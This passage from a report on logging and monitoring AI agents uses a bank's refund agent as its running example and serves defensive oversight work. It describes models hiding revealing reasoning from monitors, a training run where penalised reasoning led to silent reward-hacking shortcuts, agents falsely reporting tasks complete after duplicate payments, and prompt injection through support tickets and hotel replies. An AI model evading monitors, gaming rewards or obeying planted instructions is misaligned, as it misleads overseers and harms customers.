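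The sources also differ on whether the conventions cover planning and memory. OpenTelemetry's older page lists nine operations, including `invoke_workflow`, but none for planning or memory. That page now serves only as a pointer to the new repository. Wang's account of the new repository includes a `plan` operation and memory operations, so the project appears to have added both.

The `plan` operation began as a proposal in April 2026. In *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation*, contributor Krishnachaitanyakc (2026) argued that planning should have its own span because it has its own duration, can fail separately and has its own place in the tree. The proposal added no new attributes. Such a span would show that the dispute agent spent three seconds planning, but a reviewer would need the captured model output to learn that the plan left out the hotel.

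The memory operations are more detailed. *Memory*, a documentation page from Latitude, which sells tracing software, lists seven operations. They cover creating, changing, deleting and searching for stored records, and creating and deleting whole stores. Their attributes can include the store's identifier, the record's identifier and the text itself. If the text is missing, Latitude's software still shows that a record changed but marks it "Content not captured". In the refund case, a reviewer could then identify which note the dispute agent read but could not see its text.

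Wang notes that even with agreed names, these spans appear only if the agent's software creates them, and that they do not reveal the model's private reasoning.

### OpenAI's built-in tracing

OpenAI's development kit for agents, by contrast, records content by default. According to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*, tracing is already on when the kit runs on a server in the normal way, and the trace usually includes each model call, tool calls with their outputs, handoffs and guardrails. Developers can also add their own spans. If the bank had built its agents with this kit, it would probably have had the database result and a record of the handoff without changing any settings.

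Developers can turn tracing off for a whole program or for a single run. They can also keep the spans but leave out the inputs and outputs of model and tool calls, which is close to the OpenTelemetry default. OpenAI suggests using these controls to reduce tracing and warns against removing all visibility into the workflow.

By default, the traces go to OpenAI. A developer can also send copies to another system, or replace the default destination so that OpenAI receives nothing. Organisations that use OpenAI's API under a zero data retention policy, which stops OpenAI from keeping their requests and replies, can't use the built-in tracing. So the customers with the strictest privacy requirements, likely including some banks and hospitals, have to build their own tracing software or buy another company's.

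OpenAI's Agents API, a separate service, saves a history of each session. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* explains how to tell which agent ran a command. Each command's record includes the identifier of its turn, and the turn's record includes the identifier of the subagent responsible, or a blank if the main agent did the work. Developers can also export the traces in OpenTelemetry's transport format.

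The history does not show whether the service has shortened a command's output. If an agent ran a command that printed thousands of lines and the saved output contained no warning, a reviewer could not tell whether the command had printed no warning or the service had removed it.

### What deployed products offer

Coding assistants vary in what they export. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* reports that Copilot in the editor VS Code produces traces, metrics (running totals and averages) and events for every interaction with an agent. Copilot leaves out prompts and tool arguments unless the user turns on content capture. OpenAI's Codex exports log events and metrics, while Anthropic's Claude Code exports both and has traces in beta. A log event can show that a tool call took place, but without parent links it may be harder to tell which agent or step the call belonged to.

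Customer-service products have begun to offer similar exports. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes how to export a whole session from Agentforce, the company's agent product. The export includes messages, model calls, actions and feedback, in a format that other companies' tracing tools can read.

These products may be better documented than most. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 deployed agents by Staufer and colleagues, found that for many business agents, public information did not make clear whether anyone could monitor individual runs. Twelve of the 30 offered no usage monitoring, or only told users when they had reached a limit. The Index relies mainly on public information, so some of the products may keep better records than it reports. A bank choosing a supplier would still have to ask what records are kept, and would be wise to request a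 sample trace of a failed run before signing.

### Independent records

In all the systems above, the agent's own software writes most of the record. It is usually best placed to do this because it assembles the prompt and runs the tools. But it can record only what it observes, and a fault in it can affect both the agent's actions and the record of them.

Suppose the refund agent sends the payment instruction and the bank's payment system takes too long to reply. The harness records a timeout error, and the model sends the instruction again. The trace shows one failed payment and one successful payment, although the payment system may have carried out both. In that case, the customer would have received £480, and the bank would discover this only by checking the payment system's ledger.

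The ledger is an independent record because a different system writes it. It is better evidence of what happened to the money, but it contains nothing about the old note or the one-line summary. The bank therefore needs both records and a way to match them. It could include the trace identifier in each payment instruction, so that the ledger entry points back to the run. The OpenTelemetry conventions for MCP support something similar, according to Wang. The agent's side and the tool's side each write a span, and the software passes the trace identifier between them. (Matching records becomes harder when the two sides belong to different organisations.)

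Independence is a matter of degree. If the same administrator can edit both the trace and the ledger, the ledger helps find accidents but offers little protection against a cover-up. Sending traces to an outside company makes them harder for the bank's staff to alter, but any errors the harness made in writing them will be in the outside copy too. An agent that can run commands on the computer where its log is stored may be able to change the log. The simplest precaution is to send each entry to another system immediately and give the agent no permission to edit or delete anything there.

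### Tamper-evident storage

Tamper-evident storage makes later changes to a record detectable. A common method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short value of fixed length. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two different texts that give the same value. The software calculates a value for each log entry from the entry itself and the value before it:

h₁ = H(e₁)

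hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ) for every later entry

Here eᵢ is the entry at position i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end. If an employee deleted the old note from the fifth entry, an auditor who repeated the calculation would find that h₅ and every value after it no longer matched the recorded values.

But an employee who could rewrite the whole log could also recalculate all the hash values, so the bank needs to send the latest value regularly to someone outside that employee's control, such as an external auditor. If it did so every hour, the employee would have at most an hour to change a new entry undetected. The auditor would not need to see any customer data, because the hash value does not contain the text of the log.

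The same method can protect content that the bank stores separately from its spans. If a span contains only a reference to the customer's message, someone could replace the message without changing the reference. Storing the message's hash in the span makes the replacement detectable, because its hash will not match the stored one.

Tamper-evident storage protects a record only from the moment the software calculates the hash. If the harness recorded the wrong payment or left out the note, the hash would still match, and the bank would have an unaltered copy of a bad record. The independent ledger could reveal the wrong payment but not the missing note.

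## Planning and the need to monitor whole sequences of steps

Every operation in the trace of the disputed payment succeeded, yet the bank refunded a payment that the customer had made herself. The dispute agent had decided on the refund without asking the hotel for its booking record. A monitor can find that kind of mistake only by examining several steps together, and how early it can do so depends partly on how the agent plans.

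### Step by step, or plan first

A step-by-step agent decides on one action at a time, while a plan-first agent writes out its steps before carrying out any of them. Many agents, including Codex, do some of each.

With a step-by-step agent, a monitor has a record of the steps taken so far and, if the harness holds each tool call for checking, the agent's proposed next step. It may have no information about later steps. When the dispute agent asked to search its memory, nobody could have known whether it would contact the hotel afterwards. The omission became clear only when the agent requested the handoff to the refund agent, but there would still have been time to stop the payment.

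A full plan gives reviewers more advance notice. A reviewer who read the dispute agent's plan before the first database query could have noticed that no step involved the hotel. Software can also compare the plan with what the agent later did, and a difference may be worth investigating even when each action looks ordinary.

A reviewer can check a plan before anything happens only if the harness blocks the agent's tools until the review is over. This is often impractical because an agent may need to look things up to plan. Yet allowing lookups carries its own risk, since reading a customer's file already affects her privacy. One compromise is to allow a few read-only tools during planning and block any tool that changes a record or sends a message.

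The plan must also be specific enough to judge. In the dispute agent's plan, "check the customer's history" could mean reading last month's payments or an eight-month-old note about fraud. Some details don't exist yet when the agent writes the plan. If one step is to email the address on the hotel's website, the reviewer can't know what that address will be.

Approving a plan also achieves little if the agent can depart from it. A plan in ordinary prose is only text in the context window, and the model may abandon it after an unexpected result. The harness could refuse any tool call that isn't in the approved plan, but the agent would then behave much like a fixed workflow. For most agents, the bank would need to keep every version of the plan and check the agent's actions as well.

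### Policies on paths

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) sets out a formal way to check each action against everything that came before it. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It describes an implementation by Kyvvu, a company that employs at least two of the paper's three authors.

An agent's work on one task produces an execution path:

P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

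Each step has an input, an output and a type, which can be a call to a language model, a call to a tool, or a delegation to another agent. The same agent may take different paths on the same task, and Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths of anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands.

A policy is a function that gives a proposed action a score between 0 and 1:

πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The score is the probability that the action would violate policy j. It depends on four inputs:

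- A is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its purpose and owner.
- Pᵢ is the path so far.
- s* is the action the agent wants to take next. It has an input but no output yet.
- Σ is a shared record of facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data.

A bank needs Σ to enforce an information barrier, for example between staff who advise on a company's takeover and staff who trade its shares. If an advisory agent reads about the takeover and then asks a trading agent for help, neither agent's path alone is enough to detect the problem.

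Ordinary access control is a special case of this function. It uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns 0 for a permitted action and 1 for a forbidden one. Written instructions to the model are not a case of this function. Telling an agent never to email customer data makes such an email less likely, but the instruction doesn't stop the email if the agent tries to send it.

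Kaptein and colleagues require policies to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same score and an auditor can repeat the calculation later. An organisation can still use a second language model to evaluate the first, but the second model's output counts as another step in the path.

When several policies apply, the system combines their scores:

vᵢ = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₖ)

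If one policy returns 0.3 and another returns 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.44. This is the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent, which is unlikely when policies overlap. The score also rises as an organisation adds policies. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of about 0.64, which could be enough to block an action that each policy alone would allow.

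The overall aim is to complete as much useful work as possible while keeping expected violations within a limit:

maximise E[Σ u] subject to E[Σ v_T] ≤ B

Here Σ means the sum over all current tasks, u is the value of a task, v_T is the combined score at a task's last step, and B is the organisation's risk budget. If B is 0.1, the organisation accepts an expected 0.1 violating tasks among those running at any moment. Without the first half of the aim, the best system would block everything. The formula treats all violations as equally bad, but Kaptein and colleagues say each kind can easily be given its own weight, so that a leaked customer file could count for more than a missing document.

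### An email that breaks no single rule

Suppose the bank lets its dispute agent email hotels to ask for booking records. The agent now has permission to read customer files and to email outside addresses, and it needs both permissions for its job.

The bank also adopts one of the example policies from Kaptein and colleagues. Each data source has a sensitivity from 0 to 5, with payment records at 2 and full customer files at 4. When the agent tries to send anything outside the bank, the score is the highest sensitivity it has encountered so far, divided by 5. Any other action scores 0.

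| Step | Permitted? | Filter on single steps | Path policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the payment | Yes | Pass | 0 |
| Read the customer's full file | Yes | Pass | 0 |
| Email the hotel | Yes | Pass | 4/5 = 0.8 |

The email reads: "Our customer, whose card was copied last year, does not recognise this booking. Can you confirm who stayed?" A filter that searches outgoing messages for card numbers and dates of birth would find nothing. The card theft is confidential because it came from the customer's file, but a filter that examines only the email cannot tell where the agent learned it. A more sophisticated filter might guess from the wording, whereas the path policy records what the agent has read. If the agent had emailed the hotel before opening the file, the score would have been only 0.4.

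Chu similarly describes attacks on agents in which authorised actions combine to cause harm. For example, an attacker could plant an instruction in a support ticket, and the agent might disclose account data after reading it. Reading tickets and answering questions about accounts are both normal work for such an agent.

But the path policy would also produce many false alarms. It scores an email by what the agent has read, regardless of what the email contains, so a message with only the booking's date and amount would also score 0.8. Since the agent will read the customer's file in most disputes, nearly every email to a hotel would get a high score. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new policy without enforcement at first and checking its scores against a sample of real runs, which would probably reveal this problem within a day or two. The bank could instead give the agent a tool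 that sends hotels a fixed form with spaces for the date and amount.

The example also shows a weakness in the risk budget, which counts only the score at the last step of a run. After emailing the hotel, the agent finishes with a short message inside the bank's own system. The policy scores that message 0, so the run would add nothing to the total despite the possible leak. Using the run's highest score would avoid this.

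### Checking before or after an action

A system can check a path policy before each action or check the log against it afterwards. Only a check before the action can prevent a violation. If the bank buys its agent as a service that supplies logs but gives no way to intercept actions, the bank can only check afterwards.

Checking before each action need not be slow, because the software can keep a short running summary instead of rereading thousands of steps. The summary might include the highest sensitivity so far, the number of steps, and whether anyone has approved the task. The bank must also decide what happens if the checking software fails. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the agents should stop where rules require a guarantee.

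The method depends on dividing the work into small enough steps. If an agent writes a script that reads the customer's file and emails the hotel, the harness may record only one step, "run script", and the policy would have no record that the file was read before the email was sent. The bank could run scripts in an environment that reports each file access and message separately, or it could stop the agent from running code. Gradual changes are also hard to catch, because an agent's behaviour can drift a long way over many runs while each step stays under the limit.

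The scores are probably the weakest part at present. A score of 0.8 should mean an 80% chance of a violation, but establishing this would take a large set of runs that people had checked for violations. Kaptein and colleagues say that such data is not yet available at the necessary scale, and Kyvvu's software treats its scores as measures of seriousness. Until the scores have been tested against such data, a bank can use them to rank runs for attention, but it has no sound basis for telling its board that expected violations are below 0.1.

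### What written reasoning can reveal

The path policies in the paper depend on what an agent did. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this text, called a chain of thought, may show why they acted. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so on a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input to the next step.

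In the refund case, the reasoning might have included a line such as "Earlier card theft on file, so no need to contact the merchant." A reviewer would then know that the model had considered contacting the hotel and that it gave the old note as its reason for not doing so. The tool calls alone could not show either point. Reasoning can also give a warning before the model acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends monitoring reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, alongside other safety methods, while accepting that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

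But the written reasoning may not match what drives the action. If a task is easy enough for the model to do without writing anything down, the model may settle on an answer internally and then write a justification for it. Some models can also, to some extent, omit revealing content from their reasoning when a monitor is reading it. Even when the reasoning is informative, a deployer may not have all of it, since some companies provide only a summary.

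Researchers call a model's reasoning faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can measure faithfulness directly because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation. Much recent research therefore focuses on the more practical question of whether a monitor can use the reasoning to detect bad behaviour.

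### Measurements of monitorability

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured two things a human monitor would need. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each from 0 to 4.

They first tested the scoring by deliberately damaging good reasoning. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language reduced legibility to between 0 and 50% of the maximum, and removing important steps lowered coverage. They then scored five models on hard questions in science, mathematics and visual puzzles, using only the questions each model had answered correctly.

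| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

These are average scores, so 95.3% is not the share of runs in which the model showed its reasoning. Most lapses were ordinary, such as circular writing or missing calculations. DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. The results were similar when a different model did the scoring.

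The results are encouraging, but they don't transfer easily to the bank. Emmons and colleagues chose hard questions because a model has to write out its reasoning to answer them. Deciding whether to refund a hotel payment is much easier, so the dispute agent's reasoning is more likely to be an after-the-fact justification. The test also left out wrong answers, which would be the bank's main concern, and included no models trying to evade a monitor. All five models it tested are now old.

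OpenAI's more recent *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. It examines two indirect measures, which it calls imperfect. One is how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and the other is how far it can control what the reasoning says. Models that were better at predicting text in their initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Later training by trial and error, or on text from other models, could increase a model's control over its reasoning text.

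*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post from December 2026, adds to this evidence by collecting results that show a strong correlation between how well models predict text and what they can do without written reasoning. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, covers reports that OpenAI's Astra model can repeat part of its internal computation before writing anything, a design that might let it do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company is committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable.

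The trend may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The training does not use a monitor, so the model gets no reward for satisfying one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models that had been deliberately trained to reason in ways that are harder to monitor, for instance by compressing their reasoning, and monitorability improved in all three. The method also made it easier to predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged reasoning. However, reasoning that predicts an output well could still misstate its cause. The company that builds the model, not the bank, would also usually decide whether to use such training.

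### The Gemini 4 Argon result

Training can also make reasoning less revealing by accident. During training, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a reward without properly doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a training run at Google in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

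Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall.

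A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning became. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silently. If shortcuts then rose by 26%, it took 126 at the end, about 46 (36.4%) of them silently, so the number of silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. A monitor that only counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have recorded a large improvement.

This was one small run, and the figures may not hold for other models. But the mechanism is simple enough that developers should expect it elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the result as one reason Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

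### Whether to log reasoning

The main argument for logging reasoning is that nobody can recover it later. If the bank runs the dispute agent again on the same case, the agent may take different steps and write different reasoning. Reasoning can also help distinguish faults that look identical in the list of actions. An agent that never contacted the hotel may have left out the step by mistake, or it may have concluded from the old note that the step was unnecessary. The bank would fix the first fault by changing the agent's instructions and the second by correcting the note.

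The first argument for relying on actions alone is that the bank can check them. Its ledger shows whether a payment took place, but there is no independent record of why the model chose to make it. Plausible reasoning could also make a reviewer less careful. Like other captured text, the reasoning takes up storage and may contain private details. Developers may also change how their models reason, so an update could break a monitoring system that depends on the reasoning text, while a policy based on data access and outgoing messages would still work.

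These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the bank can log the agent's reasoning without trusting it. It could restrict access to the text, as it would for customers' messages, and read it when a path policy flags a run or someone complains about one. If the reasoning mentions a problem, the bank has good reason to investigate. But finding no mention of a problem is only weak evidence that the run was sound, especially for simple tasks, so the bank shouldn't use it to dismiss an alert about the agent's actions.

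If the bank trains the agent's model further and penalises any worrying reasoning it has found, it could repeat Google's accident. It would be safer to penalise the bad refunds themselves.

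## Tool use and the record of actions and permissions

Path policies depend on an accurate record of each step. If the step is a tool call, a single log entry such as "pay_refund, £240" isn't enough, because it leaves open whether the bank allowed the payment and whether any money moved. A useful log keeps four facts apart:

- what the agent asked for;
- what the bank permitted;
- what the harness ran;
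- what changed in the outside system.

### The stages of a tool call

In the disputed-payment case, the refund agent's model sends the harness a request to run `pay_refund`, with the hotel payment's identifier, the amount and the customer's account as arguments. The harness checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form, then checks whether the agent may make this payment. If it may, the harness sends an instruction to the payment system, which moves the money and returns a response. The harness passes that response to the model.

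| Stage | What to record | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The tool's name and every argument, as the model wrote them | The model names the wrong tool or the wrong payment |
| Validation | Whether the request passed and, if not, why | The harness rejects a request and keeps no record of it |
| Permission check | The decision, the rules behind it and their version | An out-of-date rule allows the payment |
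| Execution | Every attempt, with its time and identifier | The attempt times out |
| Outside effect | The payment system's own entry | The customer receives the money twice |
| Result | The full text that the model received, and its source | The text contains hostile instructions |

*Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between a log that includes an action and a log with enough detail to reconstruct it. If an entry shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the returned data, an auditor can't reconstruct what the agent did. Traces recorded with OpenTelemetry's default settings have this weakness because they omit tool arguments and results.

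### Wrong tools and wrong arguments

*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) sorts faulty tool calls into selection errors and argument errors. A model makes a selection error when it picks the wrong tool, invents one or fails to call one it needs. It makes an argument error when it leaves out a value or supplies one that is malformed, wrong or made up.

Validation catches only some of these errors. It would stop a request for `reverse_payment` if the bank had no such tool, but it would pass a request to refund last year's hotel payment instead of this year's, because both identifiers are real. Made-up values can also look valid. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents' failures, cites a study in which models tended to invent plausible values for missing details instead of asking the user. The bank could automatically check for payment identifiers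 that appear in neither the customer's message nor any earlier result, because the model has probably invented them.

Errors of this kind are common even in runs that succeed. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs by coding agents for "hallucinated" tool calls, which rest on false assumptions about the agent's environment. It found at least one in 43.9% of all runs, with rates of 46.6% for failed runs and 32.3% for successful ones. The affected successful runs contained an average of 3.1 such calls. An alert for every faulty call would therefore flag many runs in which the agent recovered.

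Some failures produce no faulty call. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Many tasks required a value that a model could get only from a tool, while others needed no tool. The benchmark checked whether models skipped a necessary tool, ignored its result, made up an output or used a tool unnecessarily. The best model avoided all of these failures in 86.33% of cases. A skipped tool leaves no entry to review, and to find an ignored result, a reviewer has to compare the tool's reply with what the agent did next.

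The harness may also fail to record a request that it rejects. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found this by keeping a separate ledger of the messages between model and harness. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls, and it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of its records looked complete but lacked calls that the model had made. The problem was mostly confined to SWE-agent, and only 33 of the 365 unaltered records in the study would have misled a reader. But *Hearsay* also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

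### Permission and approval

*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a separate service that checks each tool call against an organisation's rules before the call runs. The service allows the call, denies it or requires a person's approval. It stores the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier that links the decision to the request. If a bank later lowers its refund limit, for example, a reviewer can still tell which limit applied when the call was checked.

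*Faramesh* (2026) describes a similar system whose audit log contains only these decisions, not what ran or what changed. The paper argues that a record of a payment can't show whether anyone authorised it. This is true, but the bank also needs the payment record to check whether the money arrived.

Approval is also easy to misread in a log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. An auditor tests this for emails with attachments, using logs from the agent, the server that grants permissions and the mail gateway. The firm's policy requires each permission to come from a person and to name the recipient and the attachment.

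- For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment, so it complied with the policy.
- Another went to a press address after a user clicked to confirm it in the agent's chat window, but the server had granted no permission for it. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim.
- For a third email, the server's log is missing, so the auditor can't decide either way.
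- The gateway's log contains four emails, while the agent's signed log contains three. The agent may have sent the extra one, but so may a person using the same account.

A click in the agent's own interface is weak evidence of approval because the agent's software wrote the record of it. Under a draft internet standard that Zhao quotes, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The draft's minimum log fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. For refunds, the bank should also record the amount and the account that each approval covers. Otherwise one approval could appear to cover any payment the agent makes.

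### When a call times out

The double refund described earlier began with a timeout. *RetryBench* (2026) lists three things that may have happened to a call that times out: it failed before it ran, it is still running, or it finished without the agent being able to see the effect. Trying again completes the task in the first case and creates a duplicate in the other two. In the refund case, the four facts would look like this:

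| Fact | Source | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for | Agent's log | Two requests to refund £240 |
| Permitted | Permission log | Both allowed, because each was under £500 |
| Ran | Harness's log | Two instructions, one of which timed out |
| Changed | Payment system's ledger | Two payments, £480 in total |

A reviewer with only the log of requests would probably assume that the second request replaced the first and that the customer received £240. The reviewer could also be misled by software that automatically resends a timed-out call without telling the model, because the ledger may then show two payments when the model made only one request.

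*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents duplicate actions. The study ran nine models in a simulated environment with services such as billing, email and software deployment, and checked 25,930 runs against a ledger of what had really happened. The six strongest models did well only when they could find out what had happened to the original request.

| What happened to the original request | Runs with a duplicate |
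|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| It was still in progress after the timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

If a payment goes through but the reply is lost, a careful agent can look up the payment and confirm it. If the payment is still in progress, the same lookup finds nothing. Li proves that lookups can't solve this problem unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. Until the delayed payment goes through, the agent sees what it would see if the payment had failed, so an agent that retries after failures will also retry here. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent gets no error that would prompt it to check.

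In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. The bank therefore can't rely on the agent's final message to find double payments. (In Li's simulation, repeating a refund had no further effect, so the duplicates came from other actions, such as sending an email. The bank is at risk only if its own refund tool lacks that protection.)

The usual solution is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across every attempt at one action. The service carries out the action at most once for each key. When Li made keys available for every action that could be duplicated, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The rest came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried, so it is safer for the harness to manage the keys. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates a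 key like this:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

The payload is the content of the request, and the timestamp bucket is a period such as a particular hour. A retry at 11:01 could therefore get a different key from the first attempt at 10:59, and the customer could still be paid twice. The harness could avoid this by creating the key once, when the model first makes the request, and saving it in the log. A reviewer could then tell whether a second request was a retry or a separate refund.

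Waiting before retrying is less reliable. In Li's tests, with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited up to an hour still created duplicates in 16% of runs.

### Hostile instructions in results

The result of a call can also cause harm. If the dispute agent asks a hotel for a booking record, the reply might include an instruction to refund several other payments. The model reads that instruction in the same context window as the bank's instructions and may act on it. In a survey of 116 papers, Chu traces every attack on tool use to misplaced trust in the source of the instructions.

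As with the planted support ticket described earlier, each resulting request could pass every check, so the only evidence of the cause would be the hotel's reply. The bank should therefore keep the full text of each result and record its source. An example log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) labels a tool's output by origin and links the call to the session, plan and permission behind it. With entries like this, an investigator who found one malicious reply could search for every call an agent made after reading it.

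The log should also show whether the harness told the model that a call had failed. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) notes that both Anthropic's tool format and MCP have a field for this. Without that field, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether the model ignored an error or mistook it for a normal result.

### Whose name is in the log

A payment system's ledger records which account sent each instruction. If an AI agent that issues refunds logs in as an employee, the ledger will show the employee's name on both the agent's payments and the employee's own. The employee could then blame the agent for a fraudulent refund the employee issued, and the bank could blame the employee for the agent's mistake.

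NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people commonly share their passwords with agents or run agents under their own computer accounts. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. The log can then show that the refund agent made a payment on a particular employee's behalf. The IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, says in an early version of the draft that Zhao quotes that audit trails must record the user or system for which an agent acts. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Birkholz, 2026) similarly argues that auditors need records linking the user's intent, the delegation, the authorisation and the action.

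Even when an agent has its own name, the record can show the wrong actor. Many agents use a long-lived key, and NIST points out that anyone who obtains such a key can use it. If someone copied the refund agent's key from a settings file, the ledger would record that person's payments as the agent's. Short-lived credentials with narrow permissions limit the damage from theft, and some systems also make the sender prove that the credential was issued to it.

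NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems with companies, is working on these problems. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on identifying agents, controlling their access, linking them to users, logging their actions and tracking the sources of their data. The project would begin with agents used within an organisation, which has more control over them, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. It would build on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a user grant limited access without sharing a password, and SPIFFE, which gives running software a cryptographic identity.

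The paper received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The project's current web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and a resource hub, but the NCCoE has not yet published a full project description. (The page now calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI.) The NCCoE eventually aims to produce a practice guide with working examples. Until the guide is published, the bank will have to apply the existing standards itself.

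### Computer use

Some agents work through a screen instead of calling a named function for each task. IMDA calls them computer use agents and notes that they can scroll, click and type without specially defined tools. The harness still receives tool calls, but each one is a small action, such as a click, whose meaning depends on what is on the screen.

| | Defined tool | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
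| Request | Run `pay_refund` for £240 | Click at position (612, 418) |
| Validation | Checks the tool's name and arguments | Any point on the screen is valid |
| Permission | A rule can limit the amount | The same rule applies to "Confirm" and "Cancel" |
| Result | A reply with a payment reference | A new screenshot |

A reviewer needs the screenshot from just before a click to interpret it, and even that may mislead if the page changed in between. A keystroke log can also mislead. If an agent types "240" into a box that already contains "1", it may request a refund of £1,240, but the log would show only "240". Screenshots also take up a lot of storage, are hard to search and may show other customers' details.

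The harness can improve the record by saving the page's address, the label of each button and the final contents of each form. The website probably has the clearest record of what changed, but if the agent uses a browser in which an employee has already logged in, that record will usually be in the employee's name. Jin and colleagues also list the hijacking of logged-in browser sessions among the attacks on OpenClaw. For payments, the bank would do better to build a defined tool and keep computer use for systems that can't be accessed any other way.

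*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 public MCP tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of use, largely because of general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a computer. The paper estimated use from downloads, so the figures don't show how often agents called each tool.

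### Which tools to watch most closely

The bank can't examine every call with the same care. How closely it watches a tool should depend on whether the tool only reads information or also changes it, whether the bank can undo the change, and how many people or systems the tool can reach. For its own agents, the result might look like this:

| Tool | Can the bank undo it? | Reach | Suggested monitoring |
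|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a payment | No change to undo | One customer's data | Log every call and review a sample |
| Edit a customer note | Yes, if it keeps the old text | Later sessions | Save both versions |
| Pay a refund | Sometimes | One customer's money | Match every payment to the ledger |
| Email a hotel | No | Outside the bank | Check before sending |
| Control a browser | It depends on the site | Anything the login can open | Restrict the login and record each page |

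Read-only tools still need logs, because nobody can undo a leak. Reversing a change may also not undo all the harm. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, since the customer was still charged twice. A bank customer could miss a rent payment before the refund arrives.

Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by the company's business customers and other developers. Of all the calls, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is an upper bound, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes classified calls as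 having human involvement when they had none.

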